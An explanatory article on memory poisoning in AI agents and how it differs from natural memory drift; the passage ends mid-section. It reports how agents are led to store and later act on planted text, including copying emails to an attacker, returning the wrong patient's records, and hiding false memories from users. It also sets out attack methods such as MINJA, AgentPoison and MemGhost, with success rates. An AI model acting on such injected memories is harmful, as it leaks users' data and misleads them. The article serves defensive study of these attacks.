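# Memory poisoning in AI agents and how it differs from natural memory drift

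## Agent memory and the two ways it becomes false

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM) that writes text and also takes actions, such as reading email, searching the web, editing files and booking flights. On its own, the model keeps nothing from one session to the next, because whatever it reads is held in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, and each session starts with a new one. Many agents therefore have persistent memory, which is text or records that the agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. Each stored item is called a memory entry.

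An entry in an agent's memory can be false because an attacker put it there, which is memory poisoning, or because it became inaccurate through summarising, guessing or ageing, which is natural drift. Both can leave exactly the same sentence in the store, which is much of why the subject is difficult.

### What agents store

The most familiar kind of entry is a fact about the user. MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a user-specific database that fills up through ordinary conversation, as when someone asks a chatbot to remember a preference. Coding agents often keep plain-text notes that they load when they start work. Other systems keep summaries of old conversations, or records of past tasks (what the agent did and how it turned out) that the agent can imitate next time. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and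 colleagues, 2026) describes systems that also turn successful runs into general rules. Rewriting many records into fewer lessons like this is called consolidation. In shared document stores, several agents or users read and write one collection, so an entry from one person's session can turn up in another's.

Agent memory systems vary a lot in design. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, ran the same tasks on five open-source systems. Mem0 extracts separate facts from each session, A-MEM keeps linked notes, and Graphiti builds a graph of entities and the relations between them. Letta arranges memory in tiers, with a core portion that stays in context across sessions. Memora links extracted facts back to the episodes they came from. Each system rewrites incoming information differently, which affects what survives.

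Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that even a very large context window would not replace long-term memory, because a larger window improves recall within a session but its contents do not automatically carry over to future sessions or reach other users. Security questions about who wrote an entry, or how to remove it, arise only once content outlives the session.

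### One session, step by step

Yang and colleagues give a compact notation for the cycle. Memory starts empty, as M₀. Session t opens with a request from the user, xₜ. Before the model begins work, the system fetches material from memory as the previous session left it:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here ρ is the retrieval procedure, whatever form it takes, and cₜ is the retrieved context, which the system puts in front of the model together with the request. The model then acts, observes the results, acts again, and eventually gives a final response. The record of all this, from request to response, is τₜ. When the session ends, the system updates memory:

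Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

U stands for the whole update: extracting facts, merging them with old ones, linking notes and rewriting. Its form is deliberately unspecified. The notation is slightly simplified, since some agents store entries during a session, at times determined by the model, but this doesn't affect anything below.

The two equations form a loop. Old memory shapes the context, the context shapes what the agent does, and what the agent does goes into the record from which the system writes new memory. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues remove the retrieved context from the record before the update, so that an old entry isn't copied merely because the agent read it. Old memory can still affect new memory through the agent's actions and response. Error propagation can therefore occur without an attacker, when a wrong entry leads the agent to repeat a mistake and the system stores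 the repeated mistake as a new entry.

Retrieval usually means similarity search. A separate embedding model turns each entry into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It does the same for the request, and the system returns the few entries whose lists are closest to the request's. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A request like "my flight is cancelled, who do I call?" can therefore be close to an entry about booking providers even though the two share almost no words.

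Searching memory by embedding similarity doesn't measure whether an entry is true. If one entry names a company as the booking provider and another records that it no longer is, the two are about the same thing and their embeddings will probably be close together. Real systems add other signals, such as keyword overlap, recency and importance scores. Recency helps with outdated facts if someone has stored the newer fact. Otherwise, these signals also measure relevance, and a false entry can be highly relevant.

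### Writing, retrieval and use

A false entry has to pass three stages before it matters. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines these stages for attacks, and the same definitions apply to accidents.

- **Writing** succeeds if the relevant meaning ends up in memory. The wording need not survive, because the software that writes memory may summarise, filter or rephrase what it takes in.
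- **Retrieval** succeeds if the entry is among those the system returns for a later request. An entry can sit in the store for months and never rank high enough.
- **Use** succeeds if the retrieved entry changes what the agent observably does: its answer, its plan, its choice of tool. The model may also ignore the entry, or give more weight to other evidence in front of it.

A planted instruction can reach memory but rarely affect what the agent does. In one set of runs, Yang and colleagues appended an instruction to a single tool result in the first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. With Graphiti as the memory system, some form of the instruction reached memory in 98.39% of runs. The system retrieved it in only 33.43% of later sessions, and when it did, the agent carried out the attacker's aim 23.21% of the time. Multiplying these two rates gives an overall success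 rate of 7.76% of later tasks. Counting only stored entries or only bad actions would therefore be misleading, because the attack contaminated nearly every memory store but succeeded in few later tasks.

### Poisoning, and how it differs from prompt injection

Memory poisoning means deliberately planting a false or misleading entry in an agent's memory to steer its later decisions. One common method is indirect prompt injection, in which the agent reads content such as a web page or an email and treats instructions hidden in it as its own. Memory poisoning and indirect prompt injection are easy to confuse because indirect prompt injection was a well-known problem before agents had much memory.

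Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with invoices. An email contains a false statement that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to some address. If an agent without memory acts on this, it may leak one invoice before the session ends and the email drops out of context. An agent with memory may store the instruction as a user preference and apply it to every future invoice. In the notation, the planted text arrives in one observation during session t₀ and becomes part of that session's record. An ordinary injection has no effect after that session. It becomes memory poisoning if U writes the text to memory, where ρ can retrieve it in a session the attacker has no contact with.

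Injection is a way of delivering text, while poisoning is a lasting effect on the agent's memory. Either can happen without the other. For example, an attacker who can write directly to the memory store can poison it without injection.

An agent that ignores planted text in the first session may still act on it later. When Yang and colleagues tuned the text to the Mem0 memory system, the agent obeyed it in the session where it first met it in 9.68% of runs, and in at least one later session in 39.78% of runs. In at least 30% of runs, then, the agent obeyed the text only in a later session, and a test that ended after the first session would have missed the failure. With untuned text, the first-session rate was higher, at 20.97% against 14.52% for later sessions. The two rates are not directly comparable, because later sessions give the agent more than one chance to fail.

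OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers memory poisoning under ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The corresponding MITRE ATLAS entry is AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning. Both entries cover somewhat more than memory poisoning. ATLAS has one sub-technique for memory and another for malicious text that persists within a single chat thread, which is a borderline case because a thread can run over several sessions. A co-lead of the ASI06 entry argues in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) that the problem is less that a model saw something malicious once than that the system keeps trusting it.

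### Drift

Lam and colleagues define memory drift as the gradual deviation of an agent's stored knowledge from the truth. In their hypothetical example, a user says they like mild spicy food. One rewrite of the memory changes this to "likes spicy food", a later one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and eventually the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. Each rewrite starts from the previous version, so small errors accumulate even though no single rewrite is badly wrong.

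They also propose a measure. Let E turn a text into its list of numbers, as in similarity search, let M be the current memory and K the true state of affairs. Drift is then

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

where sim is the cosine measure described above. If memory and truth point the same way, δ is zero. Since nobody has direct access to K, Lam and colleagues suggest approximating it with an unalterable log of raw observations.

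This works as a definition of lost detail, but it has two gaps. First, it compares memory as a whole, so one wrong company name among hundreds of entries would probably barely change the measured drift, even if that error were the most harmful one. Second, the log records what came in, whether or not it was true, so if it contains a planted web page, a memory that reproduces the page accurately shows no drift.

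Lam and colleagues use "drift" fairly narrowly. They treat separately the case where an agent stores something it made up and the case where a fact was correct when stored but has since gone out of date. For a comparison with attacks, what these cases share matters more than how they differ, so natural drift is better defined broadly as the gradual departure of memory from the truth, or from what is useful, with no attacker involved. The definition includes usefulness because some bad entries are true. For example, an agent may learn a clumsy workaround for a simple operation, record it accurately, and keep repeating it.

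### One sentence, three histories

Suppose a company's travel assistant has the entry "Northline is our official booking provider" in its memory (Northline is an invented name), but the company books through someone else. The entry could have got there in at least three ways.

An attacker may plant a false memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a case from the security company Forcepoint. A web page contains a short paragraph, invisible to human readers, that presents a firm as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant's text extractor does not distinguish hidden text from visible text, and the model stores the claim as a useful fact about the organisation. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the firm.

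A memory can also become false through a faulty summary. For example, an employee mentions that Northline handled one trip because the usual agency was closed that day, and the end-of-session summary keeps the name but drops the reason. Lin and colleagues point out that a summariser authorised to edit memory can make a tentative claim look like a fact. They cite an experiment, PASB, in which the stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less in a new session, so the notes did affect their behaviour.

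Or the entry was simply true once. Northline was the provider until the spring, the company switched, and no one told the assistant.

If the three histories leave the same memory behind, the same request retrieves the same sentence, because the retrieved context cₜ depends only on Mₜ₋₁ and xₜ. The agent then has the same grounds for acting on the sentence in each case, and reading it more carefully will not reveal which history produced it. Provenance, a record of where an entry came from and what the system derived it from, could distinguish the cases. Stores often keep some of this record, such as a date or a link to an older note, and an investigator would have to look there.

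Discussions of memory failure often conflate three questions: whether an entry is false, whether someone intended it, and whether it does harm.

| How the entry got there | Is it false? | Did someone intend it? | Harm if the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a web page | Yes, from the start | Yes, the attacker who planted the text | The traveller may hand money or personal details to the attacker |
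| Careless summary | Yes, from the start | No | A booking outside the company's contract |
| Outdated fact | Only since the company switched | No | The same, or a wasted call |

The answers vary independently. A planted entry does no harm if no flight is ever cancelled. Entries that are all true can still cause harm. Lin and colleagues cite a study, MemForm, in which an agent's behaviour could change depending on which experiences it kept or the order in which it consolidated them, even though each experience was valid. An attacker could exploit this by supplying accurate but one-sided material, so the definition of poisoning has to include misleading entries as well as false ones. Some entries are neither true nor false. "Always book through Northline" is a rule, so the relevant question is whether someone with the authority to make it did so.

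The intention belongs to whoever wrote the text, not to the agent. An assistant that stores the hidden paragraph is doing the same thing it does when it stores an employee's honest remark. Poisoning and drift can also combine, because the agent summarises planted entries like any others. Summarising may blur an entry until the attacker's instruction is gone, but it may also make the entry more influential. Lin and colleagues warn that consolidating a poisoned entry into a high-level lesson can give it higher retrieval priority and more apparent authority than it had when it arrived.

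## How an attacker gets a false entry written

An attacker can plant a false entry by breaking into the memory store or, in some cases, just by sending the user an email. Breaking in requires far more access but is more reliable, because text from an email or a conversation must first go through the agent's memory writer. This software, usually a language model following general instructions, decides what to keep from a session and how to word it.

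### Direct access to the store

An attacker who can write to the memory database can add an entry directly. The entry bypasses the memory writer, so it is stored exactly as the attacker wrote it. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, assumes this access, and later researchers consider that assumption the attack's main weakness. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, call the assumption impractical because an outsider would first need the user's credentials.

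An agent doesn't always act on a false entry, even when the entry is certain to be stored. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tried a version of AgentPoison on memory that kept every incoming text unchanged, which for the attacker is about as good as writing to the database. The planted text was stored every time. It came with a trigger, a chosen phrase that brings the entry up when a later request contains it. On requests with the trigger, a personal assistant followed the planted text 72% of the time, a medical assistant 51% and a financial assistant 43%.

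### Ordinary use of a shared agent

Some agents keep one memory for all users, so that a problem solved for one person can help the next. An attacker with an ordinary account can exploit this just by asking questions. In MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025, the attacker asks a routine-looking question that includes a false remark, for instance that one patient's records are now stored under another patient's number. The agent uses the remark to work out an answer, and the memory writer stores the question and the solution as an example for later. The attacker then repeats the question, including less of the remark each time, until the stored examples look like normal work. When another user later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve one of these examples, copy its reasoning and return the wrong patient's data.

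Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that MINJA got its malicious records into memory in more than 95% of attempts and produced the attacker's answer in more than 70% on most datasets. They then repeated the attack under conditions closer to those of a working system. Their agent answered questions about hospital records and had one memory shared by all staff. It retrieved past examples by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The team wrote 50 versions of the false remark, all aimed at the same pair of patients.

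With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When Sunil and colleagues put six legitimate records in the memory before the attack, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to about 6% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama. Doubling the poisoned queries from two to four made little difference, but success rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three.

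The paper attributes the fall mostly to retrieval, so the result doesn't show that a well-filled memory resists poisoned entries. Correct records about the same patient tended to resemble the new question more closely than the poisoned ones, which made the agent less likely to retrieve the poisoned ones. The reported injection rate on GPT-4o-mini also fell, from 100% to about 26%, but the paper attributes this to how rarely the malicious record reached the model's context, not to any refusal to store it. On Llama, the injection rate stayed near 100% and the model still used the right patient. The false entries were therefore probably still in memory, and a question that matched them better might have retrieved them. The test was also small, and it doesn't show what happens when the memory holds no other records about the patient.

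Wang and colleagues found something similar with 2,000 legitimate entries in each store. When the store kept texts unchanged, MINJA's entries were always saved, but the attack succeeded on only 45% of requests to the personal assistant, 6% to the medical one and 29% to the financial one. It also lowered the personal assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions from 93% to 46%, which users would probably notice.

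Workplace chat has the same vulnerability. Wang and colleagues give the example of Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, where one agent serves everyone in a channel and builds a lasting memory of it. The agent includes messages from any member, or from a hijacked account, in what it summarises, and the resulting entry can affect its answers to everyone else.

Uploading a file to a shared document store takes similar access, but the file often bypasses the memory writer. Software typically splits the file into passages and indexes them for search without checking whether the content is worth keeping, so the store holds the attacker's sentences as written. Permission to upload can therefore be nearly as useful for writing a false entry as access to the database. Several attacks on document stores, including PoisonedRAG and Phantom, needed only a few planted documents to control a model's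 answers.

### Memory that selects and rewrites

AgentPoison and MINJA work best when the store keeps text more or less as it arrived. Mem0, A-MEM and LangMem (the memory component of the LangChain toolkit) instead extract what seems important from a conversation and reword it. Wang and colleagues describe three ways this breaks an attack that depends on a trigger. The memory writer may drop the trigger because it looks like noise. It may keep the trigger and the false claim but store them as separate facts, so that a later query containing the trigger retrieves the trigger without the claim. Or it may paraphrase the trigger, so that the stored text no longer matches the attacker's phrase. MINJA has a related problem because it depends on a chain of reasoning that the memory writer may cut short or break up.

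The losses were large but varied by memory system and assistant. With Mem0, AgentPoison's trigger and claim both survived in 57% of attempts on the personal assistant, 7% on the medical one and 1% on the financial one. The attack steered at most 2% of later requests with Mem0, but 31% of requests to the personal assistant with A-MEM. MINJA's success rate ranged from 1% to 26% across the three memory systems.

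Selection did not keep out false statements, however. When Wang and colleagues gave the assistants the same false claims in plain conversation, without a trigger, the three systems stored them in 87% to 100% of attempts. The memory writers select information worth keeping, and a clearly worded false claim meets that criterion. None of these entries affected the later test requests. But those requests tested whether a trigger would retrieve the entry, and these entries had no trigger, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a user asked about the subject of the false claim.

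The paper's own attack, also named MemPoison, takes advantage of this. It makes the trigger part of the claim, so that the memory writer stores the two as one coherent fact. A single turn of conversation got both stored in 91% to 100% of attempts, and the assistants followed the entry on 77% to 95% of requests that contained the trigger. When the researchers placed the same trigger next to the claim instead, Mem0 still kept both about half the time, but the attack never succeeded. Selective memory therefore mainly hinders attackers who need odd-looking text to survive intact, and is much less of an obstacle to those who can phrase the lie as a sensible fact.

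### Content the agent reads

An attacker with no account at all can still put text where the agent will read it, such as a web page, a document or an email. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, study attackers in this position, who cannot see the memory, change the agent's instructions or pose as the user. The paper identifies four channels through which such text can become a memory entry:

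- The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as told.
- The agent has standing instructions to save useful information, and it judges that the text qualifies.
- The session ends or grows too long, and the agent summarises it into memory, including what it read. This is compaction.
- The agent finishes a task and writes up the steps as a reusable procedure, or skill.

When the agent obeys a direct instruction, the attacker dictates the entry. In the other channels, the model selects what to write, so the attacker's text doesn't need to look like a command.

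Dash and colleagues trace these channels to nine structural weaknesses. Two belong to the language model, which doesn't firmly separate instructions from data and often can't match a statement to its source once everything is in one context. Two come from the agent's written instructions, which have vague rules about what to save and compaction prompts that don't require outside content to be treated differently. The remaining five are in the surrounding system. Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the save itself. Content from all sources shares one context window. Outsiders can influence when compaction happens, because long content fills the window. Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent stores it. And an agent that refines its own skills may treat every error-free run as confirmation, and so build later versions around a harmful step.

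To measure the attacks, the team built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases, and ran it on two open-source personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. After each session, a judge model checked the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The attack success rate, which counts only whether the instruction was written to memory, averaged 50.46% across the two agents.

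| What the attacker supplies | Channel | Written to memory, OpenClaw | Written to memory, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command to save something | Direct instruction | 18.25% | 42.67% |
| A command that takes effect when the user gives a routine "yes" | Direct instruction | 67.89% | 76.00% |
| One claim repeated until it seems important | Compaction | 45.10% | 85.17% |
| A false fact, with no command | Standing instructions | 8.33% | 64.50% |
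| An invented record of a past success | Standing instructions | 31.67% | 73.33% |
| A task whose write-up includes a harmful step | Skill | Not applicable | 58.33% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 66.67% |

The plain command, probably the most obvious attack, did worst on Hermes and second worst on OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues emphasise that on OpenClaw, attacks with recognisable commands or repetition did better than attacks that read like ordinary content. That is true on average, but the invented record still beat the plain command. The difference between the two agents is more informative. Both ran the same model, so the difference must come largely from their design. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, and its compaction threshold of 2,200 characters is easy to reach.

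It is unknown how well these rates carry over to other models. In the email, Slack and web-browsing tests, the researchers placed the malicious text beside the user's request, labelled it as outside data and told the agent not to trust it. A real email has no such label, which might make real attacks easier. But a real agent also has to find and open the email, so it isn't clear whether the benchmark's rates are too high or too low.

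Some memory systems save nearly everything, so an attacker hardly needs to persuade the model. Torres and colleagues sent emails and calendar invitations to assistants built on five memory designs, each with four language models. In one scenario, an email says that a colleague's address has changed, the assistant stores the new address, and the user's next message to that colleague goes to the attacker. About 98% of the planted content reached memory. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform content before saving it, fell below 100%. The high rate reflects these designs, which turn each incoming event into a memory, more than the skill of the attack. The researchers had to adapt the systems to office work themselves, so a commercial assistant might behave differently.

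Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set the attacker a harder task in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. The attacker sends a single email, gets no feedback and doesn't know which model the agent runs. The attack fully succeeds only if the agent stores the false memory, gives the user no sign of it, and acts on it in a later session. Their attack system, MemGhost, is a language model that learned to write such emails by practising on a simulated agent. In the test, a real mail server delivered each email among harmless ones. The agent read it either when the user asked about the inbox or when a scheduler prompted it to check for new mail.

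| Model | Background: stored | Background: full success | Foreground: stored | Foreground: no sign to the user | Foreground: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 96.4% | 76.8% |
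| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 51.8% | 42.9% |

Each rate covers 56 test cases. Background checks were better for the attacker with every model, partly because the agent often has nothing to report, so it sends the user no message. MiniMax-M2.5 stored nearly every false memory in the foreground but usually revealed the attack, because it tends to include its working notes in its replies. Sonnet 4.6 was the least likely to store a false memory. The counts imply that its reply revealed the attempt in at least 14 of the 15 background cases where it did not store the false memory.

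Simple emails did much worse than MemGhost on the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues tried five kinds of handwritten email, each asking the agent in a different way to save something quietly, and GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 stored none of them. But Grok 4.1 Fast stored 87.5% of the simplest kind during background checks. So an attacker may need a specially trained email writer to poison one model's memory but almost no skill to poison another's.

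OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files and loads some of them into every session. A false entry in one of those files therefore enters the model's context each time, without a search. But the attack didn't depend on these files. When the researchers replaced them with Mem0, the rate of full success in the background was still 85.7%.

The full-success rates look higher than they would for an arbitrary lie because of how Zhang and colleagues chose their test cases. They began with 200 candidate false memories, inserted each one directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour. If the discarded candidates counted as failures, GPT-5.4's full-success rate would drop from 87.5% to roughly 47%. The storage rates are less affected, because the selection did not test whether an email could plant the memory.

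Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done exposed most of the attacks but did not prevent the writes. When the user added this request, the rate of full success on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, but the agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases. The user would usually have had a warning, but someone would still have to find and delete the entry.

### Posts and messages from other agents

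Agents also read what other agents write, so an attacker can run one or more agents and post through them. The evidence for this route is thinner, and the closest measurement covers public posts, not messages between agents that work together. It comes from *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the MemGhost group. "Heartbeat" is OpenClaw's name for the timer that wakes the agent to check on things while the user is away. In the January 2026 version that the group tested, these checks ran in the same session as the user's conversation, so whatever the agent read in the background stayed in its context when the user came back, often without the user having seen it.

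The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted false posts there. The posts recommended software versions with known security flaws, promoted unsafe financial products or cited papers that don't exist. They contained no instructions to the agent. In a first experiment, which tested only the agent's behaviour within the same session, approving comments from other accounts influenced the agent more than the author's status as a moderator did. This helps an attacker, because creating extra accounts is easier than becoming a moderator.

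In the next experiments, each false post came from a moderator, and all the comments approved of it. After the background check and some unrelated tasks, the user either ended the session without comment or asked the agent, in increasingly definite terms, to save what it had learned. None of these requests mentioned the false post. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

| The user's request before the session ended | Saved when the agent read only the false post | Saved when the false post was one of 20 |
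|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| A casual hint to note anything interesting | 26.7% | 8.9% |
| A polite request to save what it had learned | 40.0% | 17.8% |
| An instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 13.3% |
| A request to review the session and save useful findings to the memory file | 91.1% | 28.9% |

In this study, the user's routine housekeeping turned a false post into a memory entry. The user had no reason to think that "everything important" included a stranger's post. Harmless posts around the false one lowered the rates considerably, and 28.9% is probably the more realistic of the two figures for the strongest request. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per condition (nine false posts, each shown to five agents with different personalities), so small differences, such as the drop from 17.8% to 13.3%, may be noise.

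Despite the zeros in the top row, OpenClaw can save to memory without the user asking. Depending on its settings, it can do so just before compaction, and in MPBench repeated claims got into its memory through compaction 45.10% of the time. A later OpenClaw update removed from the session record any background checks that found nothing to report. Zhang and colleagues argue that this fixes only part of the problem, because the agent can still process outside content in the same context as the user's conversation.

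## How a planted entry changes a later decision

A false entry in the store can change a later decision only if the memory system retrieves it and the agent uses it. How often both happen depends heavily on what the user asks.

### Competing for retrieval

Similarity search ranks entries by relevance, not truth, so a planted entry can be retrieved as easily as a legitimate one. It doesn't need to rank above the others, because it can affect the agent's decision from any position among the few entries that the system returns.

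Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested what happens when the ranking also depends on trust. (Their benchmark is separate from Wang and colleagues' attack of the same name.) In each of its 1,227 cases, the memory receives ordinary records and planted material, and the agent later gets a request to which the planted material is relevant. The memory returns the three entries that share the most words with the request. With no defence, an average of 62.55% of answers across ten models matched the attacker's aim. This figure is probably somewhat too high. A program labelled the answers by comparing words, and human annotators who checked a sample judged nearly a quarter of the answers it had labelled as corrupted to be ambiguous.

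The researchers then multiplied each entry's relevance score by a weight for its source: 1.0 for the agent's original context, 0.7 for the user's messages, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents. The share of corrupted answers fell to 52.42%. Most of the fall came from attacks that needed the memory to return several planted entries together, where the rate dropped from 51.73% to 17.04%. The rate for attacks that relied on a single plainly false entry fell only from 45.37% to 43.70%, probably because a lower score doesn't push an entry out of the top three when few other entries concern the same subject.

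Early research focused on this stage. AgentPoison assumed that the entry was already in the store and relied on a trigger phrase in a later request to retrieve it. An attacker who can't influence later requests has to rely on users bringing up a related subject on their own.

In some systems, an entry can reach the model's context without matching a search. Letta puts its core memory into every session, and according to *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT places all stored memories in context. A system can also retrieve an entry because it is linked to another one. In a Memora run that Yang and colleagues traced, the search returned 12 harmless facts but not the planted record. Memora also fetches the past episodes linked to the facts it finds, and one of those episodes contained the attacker's text.

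### Dormant until the topic comes up

Pulipaka and colleagues call their attack sleeper memory poisoning because the entry may have no visible effect until the user raises a related subject. The attacker controls a document that the user shares with an assistant, but cannot see the assistant's memory or take part in later conversations. The document contains text meant to make the assistant store a false memory about the user. These memories can concern preferences or beliefs, such as a liking for a certain brand, or actions, such as where to upload files.

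To test the later stages, the researchers put false memories in a pool with harmless ones and started new conversations without the document. Half of the new requests were related to a false memory. A separate language model chose which memories to retrieve. The ranges below cover six models.

| | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Preference or belief: retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
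| Preference or belief: used once in context | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Action: retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Action: used once in context | 60–89% | 6–17% |

Requests unrelated to the planted entry rarely retrieve it, and when they do, the model usually ignores it. A user could therefore work with a poisoned assistant for months without noticing, and a safety test of random tasks would probably find very little.

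Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they mixed email, travel, banking and Slack tasks in one sequence. With A-MEM as the memory system, the agent retrieved the planted text in 81.97% of later tasks in the domain it targeted and 66.00% of those in other domains. Obedience fell much more proportionally. When the agent retrieved the text, it obeyed it in 27.26% of tasks in the targeted domain and 5.37% of tasks in other domains.

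An attacker can also keep an entry dormant by writing it as a rule that applies only in a particular situation, such as preparing a month-end report. In the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, these conditional entries were the most effective type, with a corruption rate of 76.72% when the situation arose. This may be because such an entry describes the request that triggers it, which helps it rank highly and look relevant.

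Gao and colleagues tested whether the planted entries caused the bad answers. In cases where the memory had returned planted material, they removed that material from the context and ran the same request again. The corruption rate fell from 53.92% to 2.99% for conditional entries and to below 3% for the other types.

### Why an agent acts on what it remembers

People often assume that agents follow their own memory more readily than text they have just read from outside, and there are good reasons to expect this. Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed how several assistants arrange their context, partly from leaked system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). In these reconstructions, an uploaded document appears in the user's message, but stored memories appear among the system instructions. Storing a sentence can therefore move it from a place for outside material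 to a place for guidance. The sentence may also lose its source when it is stored, so that a claim from a stranger's web page is recorded as a fact about the user. Claude's system prompt, however, warns that stored memories may be malicious.

Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories worked best when they resembled useful context, such as a preference or a workflow requirement. The model could then follow the memory while appearing to do what the user had asked.

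The measurements are less clear than these arguments. Yang and colleagues report how often an agent obeyed planted text in the session when it first read the text, and how often it obeyed in later sessions when the memory returned the text. They used both ordinary text and text tuned against GPT-5.6-Luna to affect later sessions.

| Memory system | Luna, untuned: first read / from memory | Luna, tuned: first read / from memory | GPT-5.4-mini, tuned: first read / from memory |
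|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.27% / 23.39% | 19.35% / 47.13% | 51.61% / 25.88% |
| Graphiti | 23.12% / 23.21% | 4.30% / 30.41% | 50.54% / 0.74% |
| Letta | 24.19% / 23.59% | 25.81% / 64.06% | 48.39% / 6.03% |
| Mem0 | 20.97% / 13.93% | 9.68% / 29.33% | 64.52% / 3.75% |
| Memora | 23.12% / 23.65% | 24.73% / 32.07% | 72.04% / 49.78% |

When the attack text was untuned, Luna followed it from memory about as often as on first reading, or less often with Mem0. When the text was tuned, Luna followed it more often from memory in all five systems, but the tuning was designed to produce that result. In the same five systems, GPT-5.4-mini followed about half or more of the attacks on first reading but far fewer from memory.

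These results don't support a general rule that agents trust memory more than fresh instructions. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks in later sessions differed from the first one, and GPT-5.4-mini ran without the reasoning step that Luna had. But a stored entry can be dangerous even if the model doesn't find it especially persuasive, because it may have dozens of sessions in which to affect a decision, rather than the single session a fresh instruction has.

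### Storing an instruction without acting on it

A model that stores a malicious instruction doesn't necessarily carry it out. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) scored storage and execution separately in a four-session experiment. In the first session, the user asks the agent to look up compliance rules in a document collection and save them. One document is a fake official memo that says to copy every outgoing email to an outside address, which belongs to the attacker. Two sessions of ordinary work follow. In the fourth, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project status email. The attack succeeds if the agent sends an email to the attacker. All the tools are simulated, so no real emails go out.

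An initial screening covered 18 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), with only ten runs per model. Eleven models stored the instruction and carried it out in every run. One stored it every time and carried it out in half of its runs. Four stored it every time but never carried it out, and two never stored it.

Leong then tested 29 hosted model versions from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mostly with ten runs each. Seven sent the email in at least nine of ten runs, and another eleven sent it less often, but at least once. GPT-5 sent it once in ten runs, while its successor GPT-5.1 sent it every time, so a newer version isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't store the instruction.

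GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent the attacker anything in 40 runs each. But the user had asked only for a draft, and these models almost never sent any email, so the result doesn't show that they can store the instruction safely. In a follow-up, the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it. GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 and Haiku 4.5 in 6.

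GPT-5.4 therefore didn't act on the stored instruction because its task, which asked only for a draft, gave it no occasion to. The same may be true of the four open-weight models that stored the instruction but never acted on it, since their task also asked only for a draft. Storing an instruction and acting on it are clearly separate events, but Leong doesn't claim that any of the models can reliably store a malicious instruction without following it.

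The study also shows how easily a test can miscount planted entries. Some models called the tool for saving a memory but saved text that didn't contain the attacker's address. In a separate test on Amazon's Bedrock service, Haiku 4.5 saved a security warning about the document instead of the rule. A test that counted every save as a planted entry would have recorded these cases as failures of the model.

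Leong also ran nine of the open-weight models in a larger experiment, in which the malicious document stayed available throughout. In 1,480 of 2,520 attack runs, the agent searched the documents again during the sessions in between, and that second reading may have influenced it. But removing the agent's tool for recalling stored facts reduced the attack's success rate to zero for eight of the nine models, so the attack on those models worked mainly through memory.

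### Multiplying the stages

Because an attack has to pass every stage, its overall probability is a product:

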